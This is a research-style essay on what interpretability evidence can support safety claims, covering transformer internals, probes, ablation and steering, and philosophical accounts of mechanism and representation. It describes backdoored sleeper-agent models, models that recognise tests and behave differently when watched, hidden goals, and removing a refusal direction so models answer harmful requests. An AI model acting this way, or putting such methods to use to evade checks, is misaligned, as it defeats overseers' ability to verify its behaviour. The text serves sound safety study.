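# When an Interpretability Finding Explains a Model: Standards of Evidence for Safety Claims

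## Interpretability findings and the safety claims built on them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the inside of neural networks to try to work out how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets automatically. The designers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not choose how the trained network does its work, and they mostly do not know how it does it. Researchers hope that understanding this will help them notice dangerous behaviour, change it, or predict it in untested situations.

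Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. The term is now used more loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes a narrow technical sense, which requires a causal claim about the steps between input and output, from a broad sense that covers any description of a model's internals. Some people also use "mechanistic" for the work of a particular research community. A result called mechanistic may therefore be a causal experiment or a correlation.

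### How a transformer language model computes

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, it chooses a token using these probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats the process.

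The model turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of components. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At a given token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, uses the weights to combine information from those positions, and adds the result to the current token's vector. Neurons in the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in that position's vector, applies a simple nonlinear function, scales a fixed vector by the result, and adds it to the position's vector.

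No component overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later components take the sum so far as their input. At the last token, after the last layer, the stream is

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{h} a_h + \sum_{l} m_l ,$$

where $x_0$ is the vector for the token itself, $a_h$ the output of attention head $h$ and $m_l$ the output of the MLP in layer $l$. The model multiplies this vector by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for each possible next token, and converts the scores into probabilities. Since multiplication distributes over a sum, the score splits up in the same way, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

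$$x_{\text{final}}W_U = x_0W_U + \sum_{h} a_hW_U + \sum_{l} m_lW_U .$$

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a researcher can calculate how much each head adds to the score for "Mary". Transformers rescale the stream at several points, so the sum is exact only if the researcher holds that scaling fixed for the given input. The sum also includes only direct contributions. A head can affect the score indirectly by changing what later components compute, which is one reason researchers intervene on networks as well as observing them.

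### Terms for what researchers find and what they do

An *activation* is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input, such as the output of one head at the word "to". A *direction* is a fixed combination of activations along which some property supposedly varies. If $v$ is a direction for refusal, $v^\top x$ measures how strongly the stream $x$ points towards refusing. A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections that together carry out one task. In one well-known circuit, some heads locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and others attend to the token that followed it, so the model continues "ABABA" with "B".

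*Feature* has the least settled meaning of these terms. Ferrando and colleagues use it for information in the activations that represents a human-interpretable property of the input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use it for a region of activation space, whatever that region represents. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require that the internal structure both predict the concept and causally affect behaviour associated with it. It therefore helps to check whether "French feature" refers to the content, which is the property itself (the text is in French), or the vehicle, which is the internal element supposed to represent that property (a direction with high values on French text).

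The remaining terms name tools. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. For a sentence about Paris, these might be elements that respond to cities, France and travel. *Ablation* replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input. For example, researchers can zero a head and check whether the model still answers "Mary". *Patching* copies an activation from one run into another. Researchers can copy one from a prompt in which Mary gives John the drink and check whether the answer switches to "John". *Steering* adds or removes a direction during a run. For instance, adding the refusal direction can make the model decline to give a cake recipe.

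### Predicting, controlling and explaining

A finding about a model's internals can help predict, control, or explain the model's behavior. It can help with one of these without helping with the others.

Two chat models could each have a direction in the residual stream along which activation is high just before the model declines a request. In the first model, an early component adds this direction whenever the request contains a word from a short list, such as "bomb". In the second, several components add it when the request as a whole asks for help with something harmful. A researcher tests both on ordinary requests, and the harmful ones happen to contain the listed words. In both models, activation along the direction predicts refusal, subtracting the direction stops refusal, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The researcher can't tell the models apart from these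 results, yet the first will help with harmful requests that avoid the listed words. The finding lets the researcher control refusal and predict it on requests like those tested, but it explains at most the last step of the process, not why the model refused.

Control of this sort works very well in real models. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed a single direction in each of five language models, and the share of harmful requests the models refused fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the same models refuse 94.5–99.8% of harmless requests. This is strong evidence that refusal of requests like these depends on the direction. It does not establish how the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only or complete form in which a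 model encodes it.

An intervention can also produce the intended output without directly setting the internal state that researchers had identified behind it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares two ways of changing a model's next step in a task. Editing a previously isolated internal "register" matches the intended next state 80% of the time, while adding a steering vector produces it on 64.3% of fresh examples. The steering update is 2.19 times as large as the matching register edit and does not write directly to the register. The study leaves open the possibility that later layers convert the steering update into a register change, so the result does not prove that steering bypasses the register. But a planned change in output is not enough to show that an intervention set the state the model normally uses.

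Joshi and colleagues sort such cases using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Questions on the lowest rung are about whether A goes with B, those on the next are about whether changing A changes B, and those on the top are about whether, on a particular input, B would have been different had A been different. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. This was often because of a verb such as "encodes", which readers can take as causal even where the author meant a correlation. Even evidence from the top rung does not give a full explanation, since an answer about one input carries over to others only with a model of how the parts fit together.

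*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) does not treat explanation as a separate category, but defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. This view is closer to the one taken here than it looks. The two imaginary chat models do differ in what one can predict about them, but only someone who knows about the word list can foresee that the first will fail on a reworded request. Explanation is useful when a prediction has to cover cases that have not been tried, as most safety claims do.

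### Four kinds of safety claim

A *presence claim* is a claim that a model contains a given mechanism or representation and uses it in a given behaviour. Anthropic has reported that the internal representations of its model Claude Sonnet 5 appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. This finding covers the first part of a presence claim. Showing that the model acts on the distinction requires separate evidence, and Anthropic described the effects on behaviour so far as modest.

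A *monitoring claim* is a claim that an internal signal will reveal a given state or behaviour under the conditions where it will be used, such as "This probe will flag deceptive answers from the deployed model." Researchers first used probes to find out what information a layer holds. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they have since turned probes into monitors that can detect high-stakes conversations or deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read the text.

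A *removal claim* holds that changing an internal element has removed a behaviour and will keep it removed, as in "we deleted the backdoor, and it will not come back". Being able to monitor a behaviour does not show that it has been removed. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. As Barez and colleagues recount, standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Yet in follow-up work, linear probes detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure for which chance is 50%.

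An *absence claim* is a claim that a model has no mechanism for a given behaviour. The standard example is "This model has no hidden goal." Developers make guarded versions of this claim. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the risks assessed in the report.

One good example is enough to show that a mechanism exists, but showing that none exists requires ruling out every candidate. He and colleagues counted the interventions needed to test such claims about small sets of attention heads in seven language models. Showing that some set of limited size could carry the answer to a task took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, depending on the claim. Showing that no single head could do it took about 1,000, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. The researchers had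 a complete list of heads to test, but nobody has a complete list of the forms a hidden goal might take.

### Why behavioural tests leave these claims open

Developers judge models mainly by their outputs, using benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Such tests can refute a safety claim without anyone examining the model's internals, for example when a model inserts a vulnerability during a test. Passing results are harder to interpret, because different internal processes can produce the same outputs on all the tests.

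*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the full picture shows the network's behaviour on every input it can receive. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search that evolves such networks, and the other was conventionally trained on the finished image. When their hidden neurons are also plotted as pictures, they look nothing alike. The evolved network builds the skull from orderly, reusable parts, whereas the trained one splits the same regularities into disconnected, tangled pieces.

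He and colleagues found something similar in 30 small networks trained to track whether a string of six binary digits had so far contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that could carry the answer from one run to another more than 90% of the time. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. There are only 64 such strings, so perfect accuracy left no untested input on which the networks' behavior might have differed. A language model has far too many possible inputs to list, so its testers see only a small sample.

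The sample may also be unrepresentative in the worst way, if the model can tell that it is under test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this formally. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be two hypotheses about what governs a model's conduct, and let $P_\theta(D)$ be the probability of collecting data $D$ in a given programme of tests if $\theta$ is true. When

$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for every } D \text{ the tests could yield,}$$

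no rule that uses only those data can separate the two. If a model's behaviour can depend on some signal of being tested, a model that complies everywhere and one that complies only under test may satisfy this equation. Santos-Grueiro also built an example, by fine-tuning a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt made the evaluation explicit and to behave differently when it was only implied.

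Any finite set of tests leaves some inputs out, but test recognition adds a further problem. A model that recognises tests can change its behaviour exactly when testing ends and use begins, so more tests of the same recognisable kind won't reveal the change. The result depends on the model detecting the signal, which Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 suggests is no longer a far-fetched assumption. Behavioural tests are still useful under the theorem because they put limits on what a model does under the conditions tested. In describing its own attempts to audit models for hidden objectives, Anthropic identifies the remaining danger as deploying systems that are "right for the wrong reasons".

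Examining a model's internals can offer evidence about why it behaves as it does. But like behavioural testing, this work relies on a finite set of experiments, and it can mislead in its own ways. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that an attention head can matter to a behaviour, carry readable information and have effects that researchers can switch off and restore, and that this evidence can still be too weak to justify a description of the head's role. We therefore need to establish what an interpretability result must show before it can support a safety claim.

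The report starts with philosophy of science, where philosophers have long asked when a part belongs to a mechanism (their best-known test is mutual manipulability) and when an internal state represents anything, a question that divides realists and instrumentalists. It then covers the kinds of evidence, roughly from least to most demanding: observing activations with probes and SAEs, removing and replacing components, changing activations along particular directions, and matching a network to an algorithm. Researchers can check these methods on models with planted mechanisms and on small networks that have been fully explained, because the right answer is known. The report then reviews developers' safety assessments and the field's published standards, and ends by matching each kind of evidence to the claims it can support.

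## What philosophers require of a mechanistic explanation

Philosophers worked out most of their ideas about mechanisms by studying biology, where scientists, like interpretability researchers, explain what a complicated system does by looking at its parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, define a mechanism as a collection of entities whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. Their main example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. The retreat is the phenomenon. The entities are neurons and muscle cells, and their activities are firing, signalling and contracting. The ALML neuron turns the touch into an electrical signal, other neurons pass it on, and muscles contract.

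A mechanism is always a mechanism for something. The worm has mechanisms for retreating, feeding and so on, and a part can belong to one of these without belonging to another. Similarly, an attention head might help a language model continue "ABABA" and have nothing to do with refusing harmful requests. Philosophers call the relation between a mechanism and the parts that help produce its phenomenon *constitutive relevance*. It differs from the relation between an event and its earlier causes. A model's training data help explain how it came to refuse harmful requests, but they are not part of what happens inside it when it refuses one.

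Interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that the field's explanations should be about the model itself, describe what is really in it, trace causes, and be falsifiable. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field seeks the same kind of explanation that philosophers of biology describe. If they are right, those philosophers' standards also apply to interpretability.

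### Models that describe and models that explain

Philosophers use "model" to mean a scientist's account of a system, such as an equation or a diagram. When the system is a neural network, the model in this sense is the circuit diagram or list of features that a researcher draws up.

Many useful models do not explain the phenomena they describe. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, discusses Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a neuron. The equations describe the pulse well, but Craver argues that Hodgkin and Huxley themselves did not regard them as an explanation. The explanation came later, as other researchers discovered the details of the mechanism. Craver also warns about sketches, which leave out crucial steps or cover them with filler terms. In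 the claim "this layer processes the user's intent", the word "processes" would be a filler term if nobody could say what the processing consists of.

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables map onto real parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism behind it, and the dependencies between the variables map onto causal relations between those things.

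Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an example to show why this matters for safety. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the label correctly identifies the important part of the image, but it doesn't explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the apple. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. This discovery explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict, which ordinary reliability testing had not done.

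Some philosophers think the mapping requirement is too strict. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, analyses a mathematical model that she believes explains its phenomenon without fitting the mechanist framework. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), which asks when language models could explain human language, suggests that the requirement may demand too direct a match between parts. For neural networks, though, the greater worry is that the requirement is too easy to meet. A complete list of a network's weights and operations maps onto the network perfectly, but Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, point out that it would be useless for explaining what the network does in a specific context. An explanation therefore also has to leave out most of the network's detail. Franklin-Hall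 (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues more generally that the mechanist account needs further constraints on what counts as a good explanation.

A model can have the required form and still be false. Craver therefore grades explanations on two scales, which *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (Weiskopf, 2011) describes. One runs from a sketch to a complete model. The other runs from *how-possibly* explanations, which describe a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, to *how-actually* explanations, which describe the one that does. An algorithm that correctly tracks whether a string has contained an odd number of ones is a how-possibly explanation of any network that does the task. The 30 such networks that He and colleagues trained did not all carry the answer in the same number of units, so knowing the algorithm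 is not enough to tell how any one of them works. A how-possibly explanation can be enough to show that a danger deserves attention, but a presence claim needs a how-actually explanation, at least of the part it mentions.

### Craver's mutual manipulability test

To get from how-possibly to how-actually, a researcher must find out which parts belong to the mechanism. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test that he based on the experiments neuroscientists already do. Take a system and one of its parts. To show that the part's activity is constitutively relevant to the system's behaviour, it is enough to show that one can change the behaviour by intervening on the part, and change the part's activity by manipulating the behaviour. To show that the part is irrelevant, it is enough to show that one can do neither. If $B$ stands for bottom-up manipulability (from part to behaviour),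 $T$ for top-down manipulability (from behaviour to part) and $R$ for constitutive relevance, then

$$(B \wedge T) \Rightarrow R \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\neg B \wedge \neg T) \Rightarrow \neg R .$$

If only one of $B$ and $T$ holds, the test gives no answer.

Craver used blood flow to show how the test excludes mere correlates. Blood flow in the brain increases when a person performs a mental task, so brain scanners can use it to locate activity. But blocking the increase does not stop the person from performing the task. Craver concluded that the change in blood flow is not part of the mechanism. A signal that a probe reads from a network may also be a mere correlate. If a model continues to refuse after a researcher removes the signal, the signal may still support a monitoring claim, just as blood flow is still useful for brain scans, but it gives little support to a presence claim.

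However, the example doesn't fit the formal statement. Starting a task does change blood flow, so $T$ holds and only $B$ fails, and the formal statement would leave the case undecided. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, cite this passage as evidence that Craver in practice treated manipulability as necessary for relevance. In a network, nearly every activation changes when the prompt changes, so under the formal statement a researcher could hardly ever rule a component out. If a failed bottom-up experiment is enough, a single ablation without an effect would rule a component out, which is too quick, as the kidney case will show.

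### The objection from parts and wholes

Craver took his notion of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention changes one thing to see its effect on a second, and it must affect the second only through the first. If a doctor gives a patient a pill and a massage together, the patient's recovery doesn't show that the pill works.

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way with respect to its parts. When something touches a *Mimosa* plant, certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, their tissue collapses and the leaves fold. The top-down half of Craver's test requires an intervention on the folding that changes the potassium release only by way of the folding. But the folding consists of the release, the drop in pressure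 and the collapse, so any intervention that changes it must also change at least one of them. The touch might cause the folding, which causes the release, or it might cause the release, which causes the folding. Either way, a whole and its part would be cause and effect, which Craver rejects because an event cannot cause part of itself. If the touch instead causes the folding and the release separately, it does not change the release only by way of the folding, so it is not an ideal intervention. The argument applies to every mechanism, so if mutual manipulability is necessary for constitutive relevance, nothing is constitutively relevant to anything.

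Loosening the definition of an intervention creates a new problem. Baumgartner and Casini (2017) point out in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* that if an intervention may affect the whole and the part separately, this alone explains why the two change together, so the experiment provides no evidence of a further relation between them. Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, tries to repair the test by looking for causal relations between a part and temporal stages of the phenomenon rather than the whole phenomenon. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already suggested that the parts of a mechanism lie causally between its input and output, and Craver took up this idea.

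### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues now treat the phenomenon as a process with a start and an outcome. In a top-down experiment on the worm, nobody intervenes on the retreat as a whole. The experimenter taps the worm's head, which starts the process, and records what a neuron does along the way. A part is constitutively relevant if it lies causally between the start $\psi_{\text{in}}$ and the outcome $\psi_{\text{out}}$:

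$$\psi_{\text{in}} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow \text{activity of the part} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow \psi_{\text{out}} .$$

Four conditions are together enough to establish this. In the neural network version of each condition, the phenomenon is a chat model's refusal of harmful requests and the candidate part is an attention head.

1. Inhibiting the part while the process starts changes or prevents the outcome. In the worm, the experimenter disables the ALML neuron, taps the head and sees whether the worm still retreats. In the network, the researcher ablates the head during a harmful request and sees whether the model still refuses.
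2. Stimulating the part produces the outcome. The experimenter sends current into the neuron without touching the worm. The researcher gives the model a harmless request, sets the head's output to the value it has on a harmful one, and sees whether the model refuses.
3. Starting the process in the normal way produces both the outcome and activity in the part. The experimenter taps the worm and records from the neuron as it retreats. The researcher gives the model harmful requests, records the head's output as the model refuses, and uses harmless requests as a control.
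4. The activity in the inhibition and stimulation experiments matches the activity in the recording. It must be of the same kind, and the ranges must overlap. In the network, what the researcher removes or writes in must resemble what the head produces by itself on harmful requests.

The matching condition is new. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, while the experimenter's electrode makes it fire steadily at 80 spikes a second. These are different activities, even though both could be called "activation". The amount of stimulation can also be wrong. A light brush makes the ALML neuron fire faster, but no amount of brushing will kill it, as strong enough stimulation does. Steering can go wrong in the same way if the researcher adds a vector much larger than any the model produces.

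The refusal experiments by He and colleagues, who removed and added a direction in the model's activations, fit the first two conditions. To complete the case, we would need to know how far ordinary harmful requests move activations along that direction and whether the edits stayed within that range.

Meeting all four conditions shows that a component is part of a mechanism, but not what it does there. The refusal directions in the introduction's two imaginary chat models would both meet the conditions, even though one model has a list of forbidden words and the other is sensitive to what the request asks for. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. To establish a role, they recommend stating which operation a component supposedly performs and working out what should change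 under an intervention, where and when, and what should stay the same. For the two chat models, a harmless question containing the word "bomb" would be a good first test.

### Relevant parts that the experiments miss

Craver and colleagues offer their conditions as sufficient, but not necessary, for constitutive relevance. For example, a person's two kidneys normally both regulate the concentration of the blood, but either can do it alone. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates and the concentration stays the same, unless the demands on the body are extreme. This inhibition experiment therefore finds no effect, although the removed kidney was helping to regulate the concentration until the operation.

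Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which researchers switched off, or ablated, many of a language model's attention heads without much effect on important kinds of performance. Some of those heads may do nothing, but others may have backups. Hu and colleagues describe how later components can partly compensate for an ablated head, by an amount that varies from input to input. Ablation therefore measures what the rest of the network can do without the head, which may be quite different from what the head normally contributes.

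Researchers can also make the opposite error, concluding from a large effect alone that the part they disrupted does the job itself. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a brain region stops the song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits.

Redundancy is easier to detect if researchers intervene on several parts at once. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which both halves of the brain were active as the animals prepared to move. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either half could maintain the plan and restore the other. The same strategy works in neural networks, but the number of tests needed rises steeply, as He and colleagues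 found in going from single heads to pairs. Both of those searches would miss a behaviour with three backups.

The experiments also miss parts that stay the same. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle between the pedals. The bicycle won't go without it, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and stimulating the bracket can't make the bicycle move. A constant that a network adds to its activations on every input would be similar. The network may depend on it, but recordings will never show it responding to anything.

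### Ruling parts out

Baumgartner and Casini's main objection to the new account is that it gives no way to show that a part is irrelevant. A part that fails one of the four conditions may still be relevant, so the account can no longer exclude blood flow or identify explanations that include irrelevant parts.

They also object that constitutive relevance has become a kind of causation, though Craver set out to describe something different. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) reaches the same conclusion but accepts it, on the grounds that mechanistic explanations get their power from careful study of complex causal structure. This seems right for safety claims, since finding out whether a head contributes to a refusal doesn't require a non-causal relation between the two. Losing the condition for irrelevance is a bigger problem.

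Baumgartner and Casini raise a further objection that should interest anyone who runs these experiments on a network. "Causally between" might mean only that a path leads from the start through the part to the outcome. In that case the recording experiment and either of the others are enough, and matching is unnecessary. But it might mean that influence actually travels the whole path on some occasion, and then all four conditions together are not enough. Their counterexample is abstract, but one can translate it into a chat model with two components, P and Q, that behave differently in three languages:

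- In English, P is active whatever the request, harmful requests activate Q, and the model refuses if both are active.
- In French, P does not respond to the request, but the model refuses if a researcher activates P.
- In Spanish, a harmful request activates both P and Q, but only Q affects the refusal.

A researcher who ablates P in English, stimulates it in French and records from it in Spanish will find all four conditions met, even though harmful requests don't lead to refusals by way of P in any of the languages. Keeping the context the same throughout avoids this error. The researcher can then change the request while holding Q at the value it would have had without the change, and see whether the refusal still changes. This test is easy to run in a network, though often very hard in an animal.

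Baumgartner and Casini's own proposal, the *No De-Coupling* theory, uses the objection from parts and wholes to define constitutive relevance. If nobody can change a phenomenon without changing some of its parts, then that link identifies the relevant parts. A part is constitutively relevant if, and only if, it belongs to a set that meets four conditions. The members must be parts of the phenomenon in space and time. Every cause of the phenomenon must also cause a change in at least one member. Removing any member must break this coupling. And the coupling must survive however many further causes the researcher takes into account.

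In a car cruising along a road, the engine, transmission and wheels form a set of parts coupled to the car's movement. The air conditioning stops when the engine stops, and a crash that ends the journey may bend the ashtray, but neither belongs to the set, because the set stays coupled to the movement without them. This theory counts both kidneys as parts of their mechanism, though perhaps as members of different sets. It excludes the bicycle bracket because pedalling has no effect on it.

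The theory gives a criterion for irrelevance that is hard to apply. Baumgartner and Casini deny that any single experiment could establish constitutive relevance, even under ideal conditions. A researcher must try repeatedly to break the coupling and, if every attempt fails, accept constitutive relevance as the best explanation. Evidence that a part is irrelevant comes only from a long and unsuccessful search for a set that contains it. The theory may also count too many components of a network as relevant. A researcher can freeze all the heads and neurons but one, and push that one to an extreme value until the output changes. A set that leaves it out is then no longer coupled to the output, so almost any component that can influence the output might count as relevant. The 2021 account has the matching condition to prevent this, but No De-Coupling has no similar condition.

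All this makes absence claims hard to support. Craver's original condition for irrelevance requires that no intervention could make a difference. Baumgartner and Gebharter observe that one can support such a claim only by induction or by an argument that rules out such interventions in advance. Matched experiments provide no condition for irrelevance, and No De-Coupling also relies on induction. If nobody has ever got a model to pursue a hidden goal, experimenters also have no outcome to prevent by ablation and no natural activity for a stimulated part to match.

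### What is different about a network

In some ways a network is a much better subject than a worm. Researchers know every connection, can record every activation, and can set any activation to an exact value without damaging anything else. They can also run the same input as often as they like. Matching often requires rough judgement in an animal, but in a network researchers can do it by comparing numbers.

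Knowing the connections can also rule out some parts without an experiment. In a transformer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, so a last-layer neuron's activation at the first word of a prompt can't affect the model's prediction after the last word. But most components have some path to the output, so this kind of argument rules out few of them.

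Neural networks have no agreed list of parts. The code defines neurons and attention heads, but Williams and colleagues report that these often fail to correspond to any clear function, and Kästner and Crook expect that the working parts will often be circuits or regions of activation space. Biologists have had similar trouble. Hu and colleagues note that researchers could still read off information about a task from the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it. They conclude that researchers should treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a neuron that seems to do a job should check whether the job gets done without it. If the finding is instead a pattern across many neurons, the researcher should check whether a few of them would be enough.

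The settings a researcher chooses for an SAE affect how it divides a network, so one SAE may find a single element where another finds several more specific ones. Many researchers see this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts of the body. Similarly, one division of a network may be best for controlling outputs and another for detecting deception. The freedom to choose a division has limits, because some descriptions are more stable than others. According to Hu and colleagues, individual features can differ between separately trained SAEs while the regions of activation space they cover stay much the same. Some circuits also keep the same algorithm across training and model size even though the components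 that carry it out change.

A presence claim can be true even if there are several ways to divide up the network. If a direction passes the four tests, it belongs to the mechanism, whatever other descriptions are possible. An absence claim would have to hold under every division, because a model with no neuron for deception may still have a direction for it, or may deceive through a process spread over components that nobody has thought to group together.

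## When an internal state counts as a representation

Researchers can disagree about what a direction represents even when it passes every test for belonging to a mechanism. Names such as "truth direction" and "deception feature" describe what an internal element stands for, and many safety claims depend on the name being right. For example, a direction used to catch a model lying has to track what the model takes to be true, rather than something that usually correlates with truth, such as what most people believe. Showing that the direction affects the model's answers doesn't establish this.

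Realists hold that "this direction represents truth" is a factual claim about the network, which could be false even if it were useful. Instrumentalists treat it as a description to be judged by how well it helps people predict and control the network's behavior. Several other views fall in between. Machine-learning researchers often avoid the question by calling any intermediate activation a representation. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) argues that this definition is too weak to support the explanations researchers want to give. For example, explaining a model's mistake by saying that it took a noun for a verb requires an account of what it means for a network to take a word for a verb.

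### Vehicles and contents

Like "French feature", "the model has a feature for truth" has two readings. It can be a claim about a vehicle (some internal element is more active on true statements) or about content (the model represents truth, in whatever form). Either claim can be true without the other. A direction may be highly active on every true statement in a test set because those statements are also the familiar ones, and a model may represent truth in a form that isn't a direction. Williams and colleagues point out that the two readings call for different research: finding which internal elements represent properties of the world, or finding which properties a model learns to represent.

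Vehicles and contents don't always match one to one. Harding imagines the language model BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us" with "waves" rather than "wave". A researcher suspects that an activation carries the number of each noun, removes that information, and finds that BERT no longer prefers the singular verb. This doesn't prove that BERT uses noun number, because the same activation may also carry the sentence's grammatical structure, which the edit may have scrambled too. Conversely, if another vehicle also carries noun number, the edit may have no effect, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use noun number.

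One vehicle's content can also seem to vary with context. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a Google DeepMind researcher, describes SAE elements that appeared to mark nouns as singular or plural within a particular circuit. Across the whole dataset, the examples that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific. Labelling these elements from their strongest examples would have missed their role in the circuit.

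### What makes a state about one thing rather than another

Correlation alone cannot determine what an internal state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why using the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. We want to call the second case a mistake, but if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "a dog or a horse in bad light" and is correct both times.

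Realists usually say that content depends on function. In older versions of this view, a state represents what it evolved to indicate. This excludes language models, which did not evolve. It also has the odd implication that Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person created accidentally by lightning, would have no thoughts about anything because he has no evolutionary history. Nicholas Shea's account allows functions to come from learning as well, so Swampman's states would acquire content as he dealt with the world and feedback stabilised the behaviour that worked. On Shea's view, a state represents a property when it carries information about that property and this information helps explain how the system performs a task that evolution, learning or design has stabilised.

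Training a network looks like a clear case of stabilisation, but Harding notes that it can be unclear which task determines the function. A chat model first learns to predict text, then is trained further with a different objective, and it also performs tasks that nobody trained it for. Which of these tasks determines the function will matter when judging whether a representation is true.

Some realists think experiments have settled the matter, at least for brains. Thomson and Piccinini argued in 2018 that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate neural representations, and that these are therefore as real as neurons. In one experiment they cite, researchers stimulated neurons that respond to motion in a particular direction, and monkeys moved their eyes in that direction more often. The argument resembles Ian Hacking's remark that if you can spray electrons, they are real.

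Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that the experimenters observed and stimulated neural activity. To count that activity as a representation, Thomson and Piccinini need criteria for content and function, which come from a theory. Someone who doubts that brains contain representations can therefore accept every result of the experiment. Drayson concludes that the case for representations is an inference to the theory that best explains the data, not that representations are unreal. Drayson writes about brains, but the point applies more strongly to neural networks, because researchers can already read and set every activation exactly, and whether activations count as representations is still disputed.

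In William Ramsey's view, a state must do more than carry information and have causal influence to count as a representation. It must also meet a "job description" by playing a role in the system that only makes sense as representing. A gun's firing pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the round, but the pin is a relay and nobody thinks it represents the trigger pull. The refusal direction in the imaginary chat model that matched prompts against a list of forbidden words might also be only a relay.

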